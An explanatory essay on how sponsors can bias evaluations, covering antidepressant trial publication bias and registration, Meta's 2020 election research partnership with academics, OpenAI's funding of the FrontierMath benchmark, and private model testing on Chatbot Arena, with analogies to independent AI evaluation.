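The effect for the newer drugs was 0.29 standard deviations in published results and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the inflation had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. It fell to about zero when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The near-zero figure offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well, and companies publish results for those most readily.

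All the unpublished or recast trials were of two of the four drugs. The other two, both approved in 2013, had none. Vilazodone was the worse case, because its two successful trials appeared in journals and its five failed ones did not. A doctor who searched the literature would have found only successful trials.

The follow-up also lists the public register number of each trial that has one. All 22 trials with a number appeared in a journal in some form, while 6 of the 8 without a number did not. This is only weak evidence that registration makes a trial harder to leave unpublished, because five of those six trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and trials without a number may be older.

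### Did registration reduce the bias?

To register a trial, the sponsor or investigator publicly records its existence and planned outcomes, ideally before the first patient joins. The main US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would require advance registration as a condition of publication from 2005. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials and called for a public database of results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, but add that the lawsuits and bad publicity antidepressant makers faced might have produced much of it anyway.

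Of the researchers discussed here, only Oostrom measured the sponsorship effect itself before and after the rules. In trials published up to 2005, a drug did 0.22 standard deviations better when its own maker was involved. In later trials the effect was 0.155 lower, or about 0.07. The effect was close to zero among trials that were individually registered, but these made up only 12% of the sample, and their difference from the unregistered trials could more easily be due to chance than the drop after 2005 could.

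It is hard to say how much of this drop registration caused. The effect declined gradually, and the 2007 law and changing attitudes to openness came during the same years. Comparing registered with unregistered trials does not solve the problem, because the registered trials of a given pair of drugs came out about ten years later on average. Oostrom also found larger sponsorship effects for drugs that were early in their class and for drugs that sold well, so companies may have had less to gain from a flattering result as these classes aged.

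The change was much sharper in publicly funded trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered in advance, but none of the earlier ones had.

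Kaplan and Irvin also looked at what the later researchers could have reported if they had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If none of these were among the two trials that succeeded on the main measure, researchers could have reported a benefit in 14 of the 25 (56%), almost exactly the old rate.

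This makes outcome switching a plausible but unproven explanation for the earlier successes. Because every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in running most of its large trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

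They do have evidence against some of the alternative explanations. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed, so tougher comparators don't explain the decline in positive results. Among the trials on their list whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, about 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. So the decline isn't only due to many early trials measuring blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival.

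The heart trials provide little evidence about sponsors' influence. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those found no benefit, but the earlier trials disclosed industry support too inconsistently for a comparison. If registration caused the drop in positive results, it did so by restraining scientists who wanted their treatment to work, whoever was paying. That would also be relevant to outside AI evaluators, who may hope for a striking result for reasons unrelated to the developer.

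Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, compared the p-values of registered and unregistered trials from the same years. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. This threshold is only a convention, so p-values should be distributed smoothly around it when results are reported honestly. A surplus just below 5% suggests that someone adjusted the analysis until the result was significant, or withheld results that narrowly missed the threshold.

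Researchers collected 10,120 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,810 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, about 74% of them industry-sponsored. All the trials were eventually registered, so "unregistered" here means registered after the trial had started. Among these late-registered trials, results were about 54% more frequent just past the threshold for statistical significance than just short of it. Trials registered on time showed no detectable jump at the threshold. Secondary outcomes, which matter less, showed no jump in either group.

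Trials registered on time also tend to be better in other ways, such as having an independent committee to monitor the data. Decker and Ottaviani therefore adjusted for such differences when they compared results in a narrow band around the significance threshold. Before adjustment, 63% of results in that band from trials registered late were significant, compared with about 55% from trials registered on time. When they compared trials by the same sponsor and adjusted for the other features, the gap grew to about 12 percentage points.

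This is better evidence of a causal effect than the comparisons over time, because a sponsor's general carelessness or dishonesty cannot explain a difference among its own trials. But the estimate is imprecise and shrinks towards zero when the band is wider. A company might also promptly register the trials it runs most carefully. Fewer than a tenth of the eligible trials in the register had reported an exact p-value, and the method cannot assess the rest. Decker and Ottaviani cite an earlier paper by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no effect of the journals' rule on publication bias.

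### Accepting a study before its results exist

With registration alone, the decision to publish still comes after the result is known. In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question and methods, reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal decides whether to accept the study before anyone has collected the data. Editors then can't reject it for a dull result, and the researchers have less reason to look for an exciting one.

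Mellor's *Preregistration Templates Special Issue Editorial* cites Scheel and colleagues (2021) among the studies that associate this kind of advance commitment with more null results. Their comparison comes from psychology, where usually no company has a product at stake. It is also weak evidence that the commitment causes the difference, because researchers choose whether to make it. They may do so for the hypotheses they doubt, which would produce more null results even if the commitment did not change their behaviour.

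Opinion on preregistration in general is divided. Mellor writes that it "seems to work", while van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, started their research from the position that evidence that it prevents bias had been lacking. More than 300 journals offered registered reports by late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt them. Registered reports therefore remain largely untested in company-funded drug trials, where they might matter most.

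### Late entries, switched outcomes and uncollected fines

Many researchers still register late or not at all. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Only 69 (53%) were registered in advance, even with nearly a month's grace. Among late registrations the typical delay was 632 days, by which time researchers may have a fair idea of how a trial is going.

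Registering on time doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes either. In 24 of the 69 trials, the main outcome in the article differed substantively from the registered one. Only 37 of the original 130 trials (28%) were both registered on time and reported with their main outcomes as registered.

Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, found somewhat better figures among 100 trials whose articles gave a registration number. They judged that 23% of the trials were registered late, and 25 of 135 main outcomes (about 19%) did not match the register. Researchers had registered seven of those 25 as secondary outcomes, then promoted them to main outcomes. Company-funded trials did no worse than the others, which fits the Cochrane review's finding on selective outcome reporting.

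Even these checks can miss a switch, because researchers may edit a register entry after the trial begins. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Changes to Prespecified Trial Outcomes* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues) examined the full edit history of 1,747 trials at German university hospitals. In 592 of them (34%), someone had changed an outcome in some way after the trial began. Some changes will have been minor or well justified. But anyone who compares an article only with the latest version of the entry will find that they agree. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions but doesn't display them prominently.

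Researchers have faced little penalty for breaking the rules. US law gives them 21 days after the start of a trial to register it and generally a year after collecting the main data to report results. The fine for not reporting can exceed $10,000 a day. According to Decker and Ottaviani, the FDA had issued four notices of non-compliance and no fines by April 2023. In the 2022 follow-up, Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected over $5 billion in fines.

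Journals have not been much stricter. Cristea and colleagues found 60 trials that had not registered in advance, and 24 of them were published in journals whose instructions required it. The editors' committee used to keep a list of journals that said they followed its recommendations. According to metaresearch.nl's *Registration in Clinical Trials*, it stopped in April 2025 because many of those journals didn't follow them and the committee could hardly check.

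### What a register cannot replace

Still, registration now lets anyone list the trials that researchers planned and see which ones have no reported results, as a post on a PLOS blog points out. Before public registers, outsiders usually had no way of knowing that an unreported trial existed.

A register entry contains much less than the FDA's file. It need not include a full analysis plan, and for many trials it never includes results. Turner could correct the published effect of antidepressants because the FDA had the failed trials' results and because companies had committed to a method before they knew the results. Companies complied with the FDA's requirements because they could not sell the drug otherwise. The FDA's file is also incomplete, because it covers the trials that companies run to win approval but not the many that they run afterwards.

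The difference would also matter for AI evaluations. If a developer commissioned five outside tests and published two, readers could see from a register of planned tests that three were missing. Only someone with the power to demand all five results could find out whether those three were alarming. The same applies when a developer privately tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score.

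Neither registration nor access to every result corrects a badly designed comparison. Turner and colleagues compared each drug with a placebo, so a badly dosed rival could not distort their figures. In a head-to-head trial, however, a company can register a poor dose of the rival drug, follow its protocol and publish on time, and the register will show no departure from the plan. To prevent this, someone who knows the rival drug has to read the plan and object to the dose before the trial begins.

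## Meta's 2020 election studies: independent academics inside a company's platform

Social media researchers can rarely check a company's study by running their own, because the company holds the data on what people saw and controls what they see next. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* contrasts this with the drug, tobacco and food industries, where outsiders can usually buy the product and test it themselves. Outsiders who want to test an unreleased AI model have much the same problem as social media researchers.

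In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) and outside academics began a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected politics during that year's US election. The academics knew that people would doubt anything they published with the company, so they set unusually strict terms. They had the final say on the design for every paper, a power that academics in company-funded drug trials often lack.

### The terms of the partnership

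Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, describe how the project worked. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side. They chose 15 other researchers, and Meta had no veto over their choices. There were five main safeguards:

- The academics and their universities took no money from Meta, not even for student assistants. Meta paid for the research itself, including recruitment, data collection and fees to participants.
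- The team registered its plans on 23 September 2020, the day before the feed experiments began.
- Every paper had "core authors", all of them academics, who had the final say over the plan and the text.
- Meta could read each paper before publication, but could only request changes to protect confidential or personal information.
- Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project from outside both teams and was free to publish his criticisms.

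Hendrix (2023) reports in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that Wagner observed 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He also read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. Wagner told Hendrix that another rule barred Meta staff outside the research team from learning the results until shortly before publication, though the partners later relaxed it.

Meta's researchers still helped design the studies, wrote the code that turned raw platform data into usable tables, and ran most of the first analyses. The academics reviewed the code, looked at samples of data through screen sharing, and reran analyses themselves where Meta could remove identifying information. Meta also reviewed the proposed studies for legal, privacy and feasibility problems before anyone analysed data. When Facebook (2020) announced the project, it promised not to restrict the academics'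 questions or conclusions. The promise about questions is hard to reconcile with Meta's power to reject a study as infeasible.

### Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to choose which posts to show first. Many people suspected that this ranking was dividing Americans politically. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested this by giving some users a feed with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the design and results.

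In August 2020, the team invited adult users in the United States through messages at the top of their feeds. Those who agreed answered up to five surveys and let the researchers see their activity on the platform. A random draw determined which feed each participant got from 24 September to 23 December. The researchers predicted that the chronological feed would reduce political polarisation, but also lead people to learn less about the campaign and take less part in it.

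The new feed led users to spend much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, it reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

The two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, either on the issues or in how they felt about the other party. They also did not differ significantly in political knowledge or turnout.

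This is decent evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months, around a bitter election, had little effect on people's attitudes. It is weaker evidence that ranking does no harm, because the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, add that polarisation may build up over years of use, and a break of a few weeks might not undo it.

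### The control group's feed changed during the experiment

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the changes had altered the control condition, because users in it no longer saw Meta's usual ranking.

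Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of views of news articles to see how much the emergency changes might matter. The share of those views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year they studied. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of that gap.

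A rough calculation gives some idea of how much. The experiment lasted 91 days, and 51 of them came on or after 3 November. Suppose the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on each of those days and did nothing to the chronological feed. If the chronological feed has a score of 100, the ranked feed averaged 59.1, and its normal level *U* comes from

59.1 = *U* × (40/91 + 0.76 × 51/91)

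so *U* is about 68. Without the emergency changes, the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41%. On these assumptions the ranking still looks better than no ranking, but by a smaller margin.

The inputs are uncertain, though. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two misinformation reports. False claims may also have surged after the election, in which case the 24% figure would understate the effect of the emergency changes. The dates of the changes are also uncertain. The full list of 63 is not public, but *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo that covers 12 of them. On 30 November, Meta withdrew one that demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, and it withdrew several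 others in early December. Anyone with the experiment's data could learn more by comparing the two feeds separately before and after 3 November.

According to Jackson, the study's authors stand by their process and results, and point out that they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also written that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Both replies are fair but incomplete. Random assignment still gives a sound comparison between the chronological feed and the feed Meta was running that autumn. But readers who want to know what Facebook's ranking does in an ordinary month also need to know that Meta had temporarily changed it to reduce misinformation. If exposure to misinformation affects people's attitudes, the experiment may also have missed some of the benefit of switching off the ordinary ranking.

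Preregistration could not prevent this, because it committed the researchers to a plan but did not require Meta to keep its product the same. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows outsiders are studying it could improve its behaviour while the study runs. They do not show that Meta did this, and widespread false claims of election fraud were reason enough for emergency measures. A developer that tightened an AI model's filters during an outside test would create the same problem, whatever its motive.

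### Not knowing what to ask for

Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical" and path-breaking, and said the academics could not have done them without Meta. The two teams often disagreed about methods, and the academics made the final choice. Even so, Wagner did not want the project used as a model. In a commentary quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), he wrote that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

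One reason was that Meta limited the questions the academics could study. Some of them wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether these reduced polarisation or false beliefs. Meta refused, so the experiments could only remove or reduce what already existed, such as ranking, reshared posts, political ads or use of the whole platform. They could show whether removing a feature helped, but not whether Meta could have built a better one. The second question might have been more awkward for Meta, because if a better version was possible, people could ask why the company hadn't built it.

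The academics also depended on Meta to tell them what data existed. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. He saw one episode that fit this description. The lead academics on one paper had asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta had refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of them remarked that it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that that would have been possible. When reminded of the refusal, the researcher explained that another of the project's papers was using a different kind of network data.

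Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had held something back or whether they and the academics had misunderstood each other. He saw no sign that Meta's researchers withheld advice on methods. Either way, the academics wrote a paper without data they wanted and might have been able to get.

None of the five safeguards deals with this problem. Researchers can't include a dataset in their registered plan if they don't know it exists, and control over the text doesn't help them find it. An observer may attend 350 meetings without learning about data that nobody mentions. AI evaluators face the same risk when they don't know which internal tests a developer has run or which versions of a model it has kept. Wagner suggests giving researchers inside companies legal protection so that they can speak more openly about what data the company has.

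Refusing Meta's money made the access problem worse. Academics who work with social media companies often get the raw data by becoming temporary employees. This group declined to do so to protect its independence, so it never had the raw data on its own computers. Wagner also pointed out that many researchers outside rich universities could not afford to work unpaid for years, or to hire their own assistants and public relations firm, as this group did.

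Relying on a company's data is risky even when the company means well. According to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*, Facebook had earlier given at least 110 researchers a dataset for studying politics that accidentally left out almost half of its US users. The missing users were those without a detectable political affiliation.

### Publication and publicity

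The project planned about 17 papers, and the team had to decide which to finish first. Meta's researchers recommended the experiments on the platforms, and they also told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed. The first papers came out in July 2023 and led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner also gives an innocent explanation for the order: the experiments needed less data preparation, and leading journals like causal evidence. His account does not settle which reason mattered more, but it shows that a company can influence which results the public hears first without suppressing any.

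Meta was also free to interpret the results in public. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. *Science* also disputed Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

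Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise a subtler complaint about statistical standards. In another of the project's experiments, some people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Leaving was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, and the result was no longer considered significant. Meta's own researchers had used a looser threshold of 0.1 in an earlier paper on the platform's benefits to well-being.

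This seems to me the weakest of the criticisms.

A team that tests 20 outcomes should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance, so some correction is sensible, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. The inconsistency still matters, because the same p-value could count as a benefit in one company-linked paper and as no effect in another.

Allcott and colleagues had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on each platform, but Meta considers this sensitive business information, so the paper gives each person's use relative to the average instead. This did not affect the experimental results. Meta requested no changes when it reviewed the paper's text.

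The safeguards gave the academics most protection in the analysis and writing, and least in the steps that came before:

| Channel of bias | Protection | What Meta could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of researchers | Stroud and Tucker chose the team, and Meta had no veto | Benefit from a pool of academics who already worked with a consortium it had co-founded |
| Questions | Academics proposed the papers | Reject studies as infeasible, and refuse to build new kinds of feed |
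| Comparator | Registered plans | Change the usual ranking during the experiment |
| Data | Code review, screen sharing and some reruns | Keep the raw data, and not mention other useful data |
| Analysis and text | Registered plans, and academics' final say | Argue for its preferred methods |
| Publication | No veto over findings | Influence the order of papers, withhold business figures and promote its own interpretation |

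### Company ties across the field

The limits on what researchers can ask may extend well beyond this project. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 social media papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers made any such tie visible to readers.

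Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. One would expect this if companies prefer research that puts the responsibility on users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot show that company support changed anyone's topic. A company may support people who already study what suits it, without influencing their work, which would skew what the field studies without biasing any single paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also define ties broadly enough to include unpaid collaboration, so the election project's academics would count as tied to Meta even though they refused its money.

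### Access after 2020

By May 2025, Iyer had listed six published papers from the project, including the one on leaving the platforms and another on how misinformation spread. Meta did not set up a similar partnership for the 2024 election, according to Jackson. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they used a dataset Facebook had not updated since 2022.

Researchers can sometimes study a platform without the company's help. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on a later experiment that found X's feed algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right. Philine Widmer and her colleagues ran it without the direct involvement of a technology company, partly to be independent. The different result can't be attributed to that independence, since the platform was different too. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had found no effect because an algorithm's effects persist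 after it is switched off.

The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data. Bagchi and colleagues think that such laws could make independent audits possible if regulators enforce them properly. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, are less hopeful, because platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly or not at all. They want pressure from public opinion and the news media as well as a strong oversight body. Even if platforms complied fully, researchers would still need to find out which data to request. Access to data would also not have been enough for the chronological feed experiment, which required Meta to change what its users saw.

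## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: benchmarks that developers fund or test on in private

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Two of the best known, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, became controversial in 2025 because of developers' involvement in them. Both measure capability, and developers want high capability scores, so any bias should push the scores up.

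### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI was funding it. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems private so that models could not learn the answers in training.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. It owned them all and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

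Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model. OpenAI advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2% for o3, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch added a line to its paper that day thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until people complained online the following month.

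Some of the complaints came from mathematicians who had written the problems. More than 60 had contributed, and many did not know that OpenAI was involved. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly assumed that only Epoch would use them. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work.

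Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used them to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not check either statement. A company can also benefit from a private test without training on it, for instance by scoring many experimental models and continuing with the methods that do best. OpenAI could do this at any time, an option its competitors lacked.

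### OpenAI's score for o3 and Epoch's

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10% on 18 April, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

The gap has several possible innocent explanations. One is that OpenAI used more computing power. When it announced the December score, its research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model did a great deal of computing on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, so the company had not hidden that the number depended on the settings.

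The model had also changed. OpenAI said it had tuned the public version for speed, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, also concluded that the public model was different.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two more possible explanations: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, and it used a different set of problems, 180 compared with Epoch's 290. The different problems probably can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's score of 25.2% means o3 solved about 45 of the 180 problems. If all 180 were still in the larger set and o3 had failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored about 16%.

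The gap is poor evidence that OpenAI had tuned o3 to the problems it could see, because Epoch's test consisted mostly of those same problems. If the public o3 had learned the answers, it should have done well on Epoch's test too. Tuning could explain the gap only if it had affected the December version and not the public one, and the difference in computing power is a simpler explanation.

Epoch's own settings can also make a model look worse than it is, so an independent score is not necessarily more accurate than the developer's. In November 2025, Epoch began letting models process ten times as much text on each problem because newer models kept reaching the old limit.

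One pair of scores is not enough to tell whether developers generally report higher scores than outsiders find. That would require rerunning the evaluations behind many announced scores, first with each developer's settings and then with a common set of settings. If the gap disappeared with the developer's settings, it would come from choices that the developer could disclose.

### How a holdout set can reveal tuning

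A holdout set is a group of test questions that the developer does not see. If a model does much better on the questions its developer has seen than on equally hard holdout questions, the developer has probably tuned it to the test, deliberately or by accident.

FrontierMath now consists of Tiers 1–3 and the harder Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 private problems, along with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20 completely. Epoch has reported separate results for three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

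| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what tuning would produce. But the three results aren't independent, because the models faced the same 48 problems, and the withheld ones may be easier. Testing other companies' models on both groups would show whether the withheld problems are easier.

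On FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions were withheld. With so few withheld solutions, the gap could easily be chance. But the 95% interval runs from about 4 points worse to 25 points better, so a substantial advantage is also possible. A holdout set has to be fairly large to distinguish between the two.

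Withholding only the solutions also leaves a gap, because a company with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still get the problems, when the proper test was to use ones that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Withholding problems completely, as Epoch does with 20 of them, is a better safeguard.

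### What Epoch has changed

Epoch now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also discloses payments for particular tests. When xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, Epoch reported the payment and said that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results however the model performs. The payment evidently did not produce a flattering score on Tier 4, where Grok 4 scored 2%, although technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems.

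When problems are kept secret, few people can check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. All the results in the table above come from the older version, so some of the failures may have been due to Epoch's mistakes. These errors were a much larger problem for the accuracy of the scores than anything OpenAI has been shown to have done.

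Epoch's newer benchmarks partly avoid the problem of secret answers by using questions that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, written in the formal language Lean so that a computer can check a proof. Developers can't get the solutions from Epoch because it doesn't have them. Developers still help pay for another collection, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, because Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions. It promises to offer that access on uniform terms and to give no company exclusive access.

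### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. On its scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, ignoring ties.

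In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers had tested several versions of a model under false names and made public only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had 10, and the team found none from academic laboratories.

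Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and so had a commercial interest in the result. They disclosed their affiliation and said they began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. However, much of the evidence consists of counts that Arena could check against its own records.

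Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's systems could handle, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. The programmer Simon Willison thought this reply missed the main point, which was that a developer could still test dozens of versions, release the highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished. This resembles the selective publication of drug trials, except that the developer chooses which product to release as well as which results to publish.

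### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a developer tests *n* versions that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some noise, because a different set of voters judged each version. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the expected highest score is

true score + σ × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the average of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. So the best of 27 equally good versions scores about two standard deviations above its true level by luck alone.

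That can be converted into Arena points. When two models are evenly matched, one extra point raises a model's expected vote share by about 0.14 percentage points. With *N* votes, the standard error of the vote share is about 50/√*N* percentage points, so σ is roughly 347/√*N* points. This estimate treats the opponents' scores as known.

| Votes for each version | Noise (σ) | Expected gain from picking the best of 27 |
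|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the difference was ordinary noise, because the margins of error, around 20 points either way, overlapped. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the best of several scores benefits from that noise.

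Arena had a stronger objection to the size of the claimed effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, but about 50 from testing twenty in another. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the team had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points from luck alone, which is much closer to Arena's figure than to the simulated ones.

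The gain also shrinks as new votes come in. If a developer picks the best of 27 after 1,000 votes each, and the winner then gets 2,000 new votes, only a third of its votes come from before the selection, so the expected gain falls from 22 points to about 7. Dropping the earlier votes would remove the gain.

These calculations assume that the noise in each version's score is independent, which is roughly true when different people vote on each. On a benchmark with fixed questions, similar models tend to fail the same ones, so each extra version adds less to a developer's chance of getting a high score by luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions may need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. An outsider can't choose the right correction without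 knowing how many versions the developer tried and how similar they were.

Yang and Chen also looked at 394 pairs of models ranked one place apart on another leaderboard, where the scores came from fixed questions. In 391 of the pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no private testing.

### Tuning a model to the voters

Real versions of a model differ in quality, so private testing also helps a developer find one that voters truly prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in voters' preferences, which would remain with new votes. Arena considers this use of private testing a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if Arena's voters like the same things as other users.

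Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please human judges. The original score was for this version, which ordinary users did not have. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and promised to add the publicly available version.

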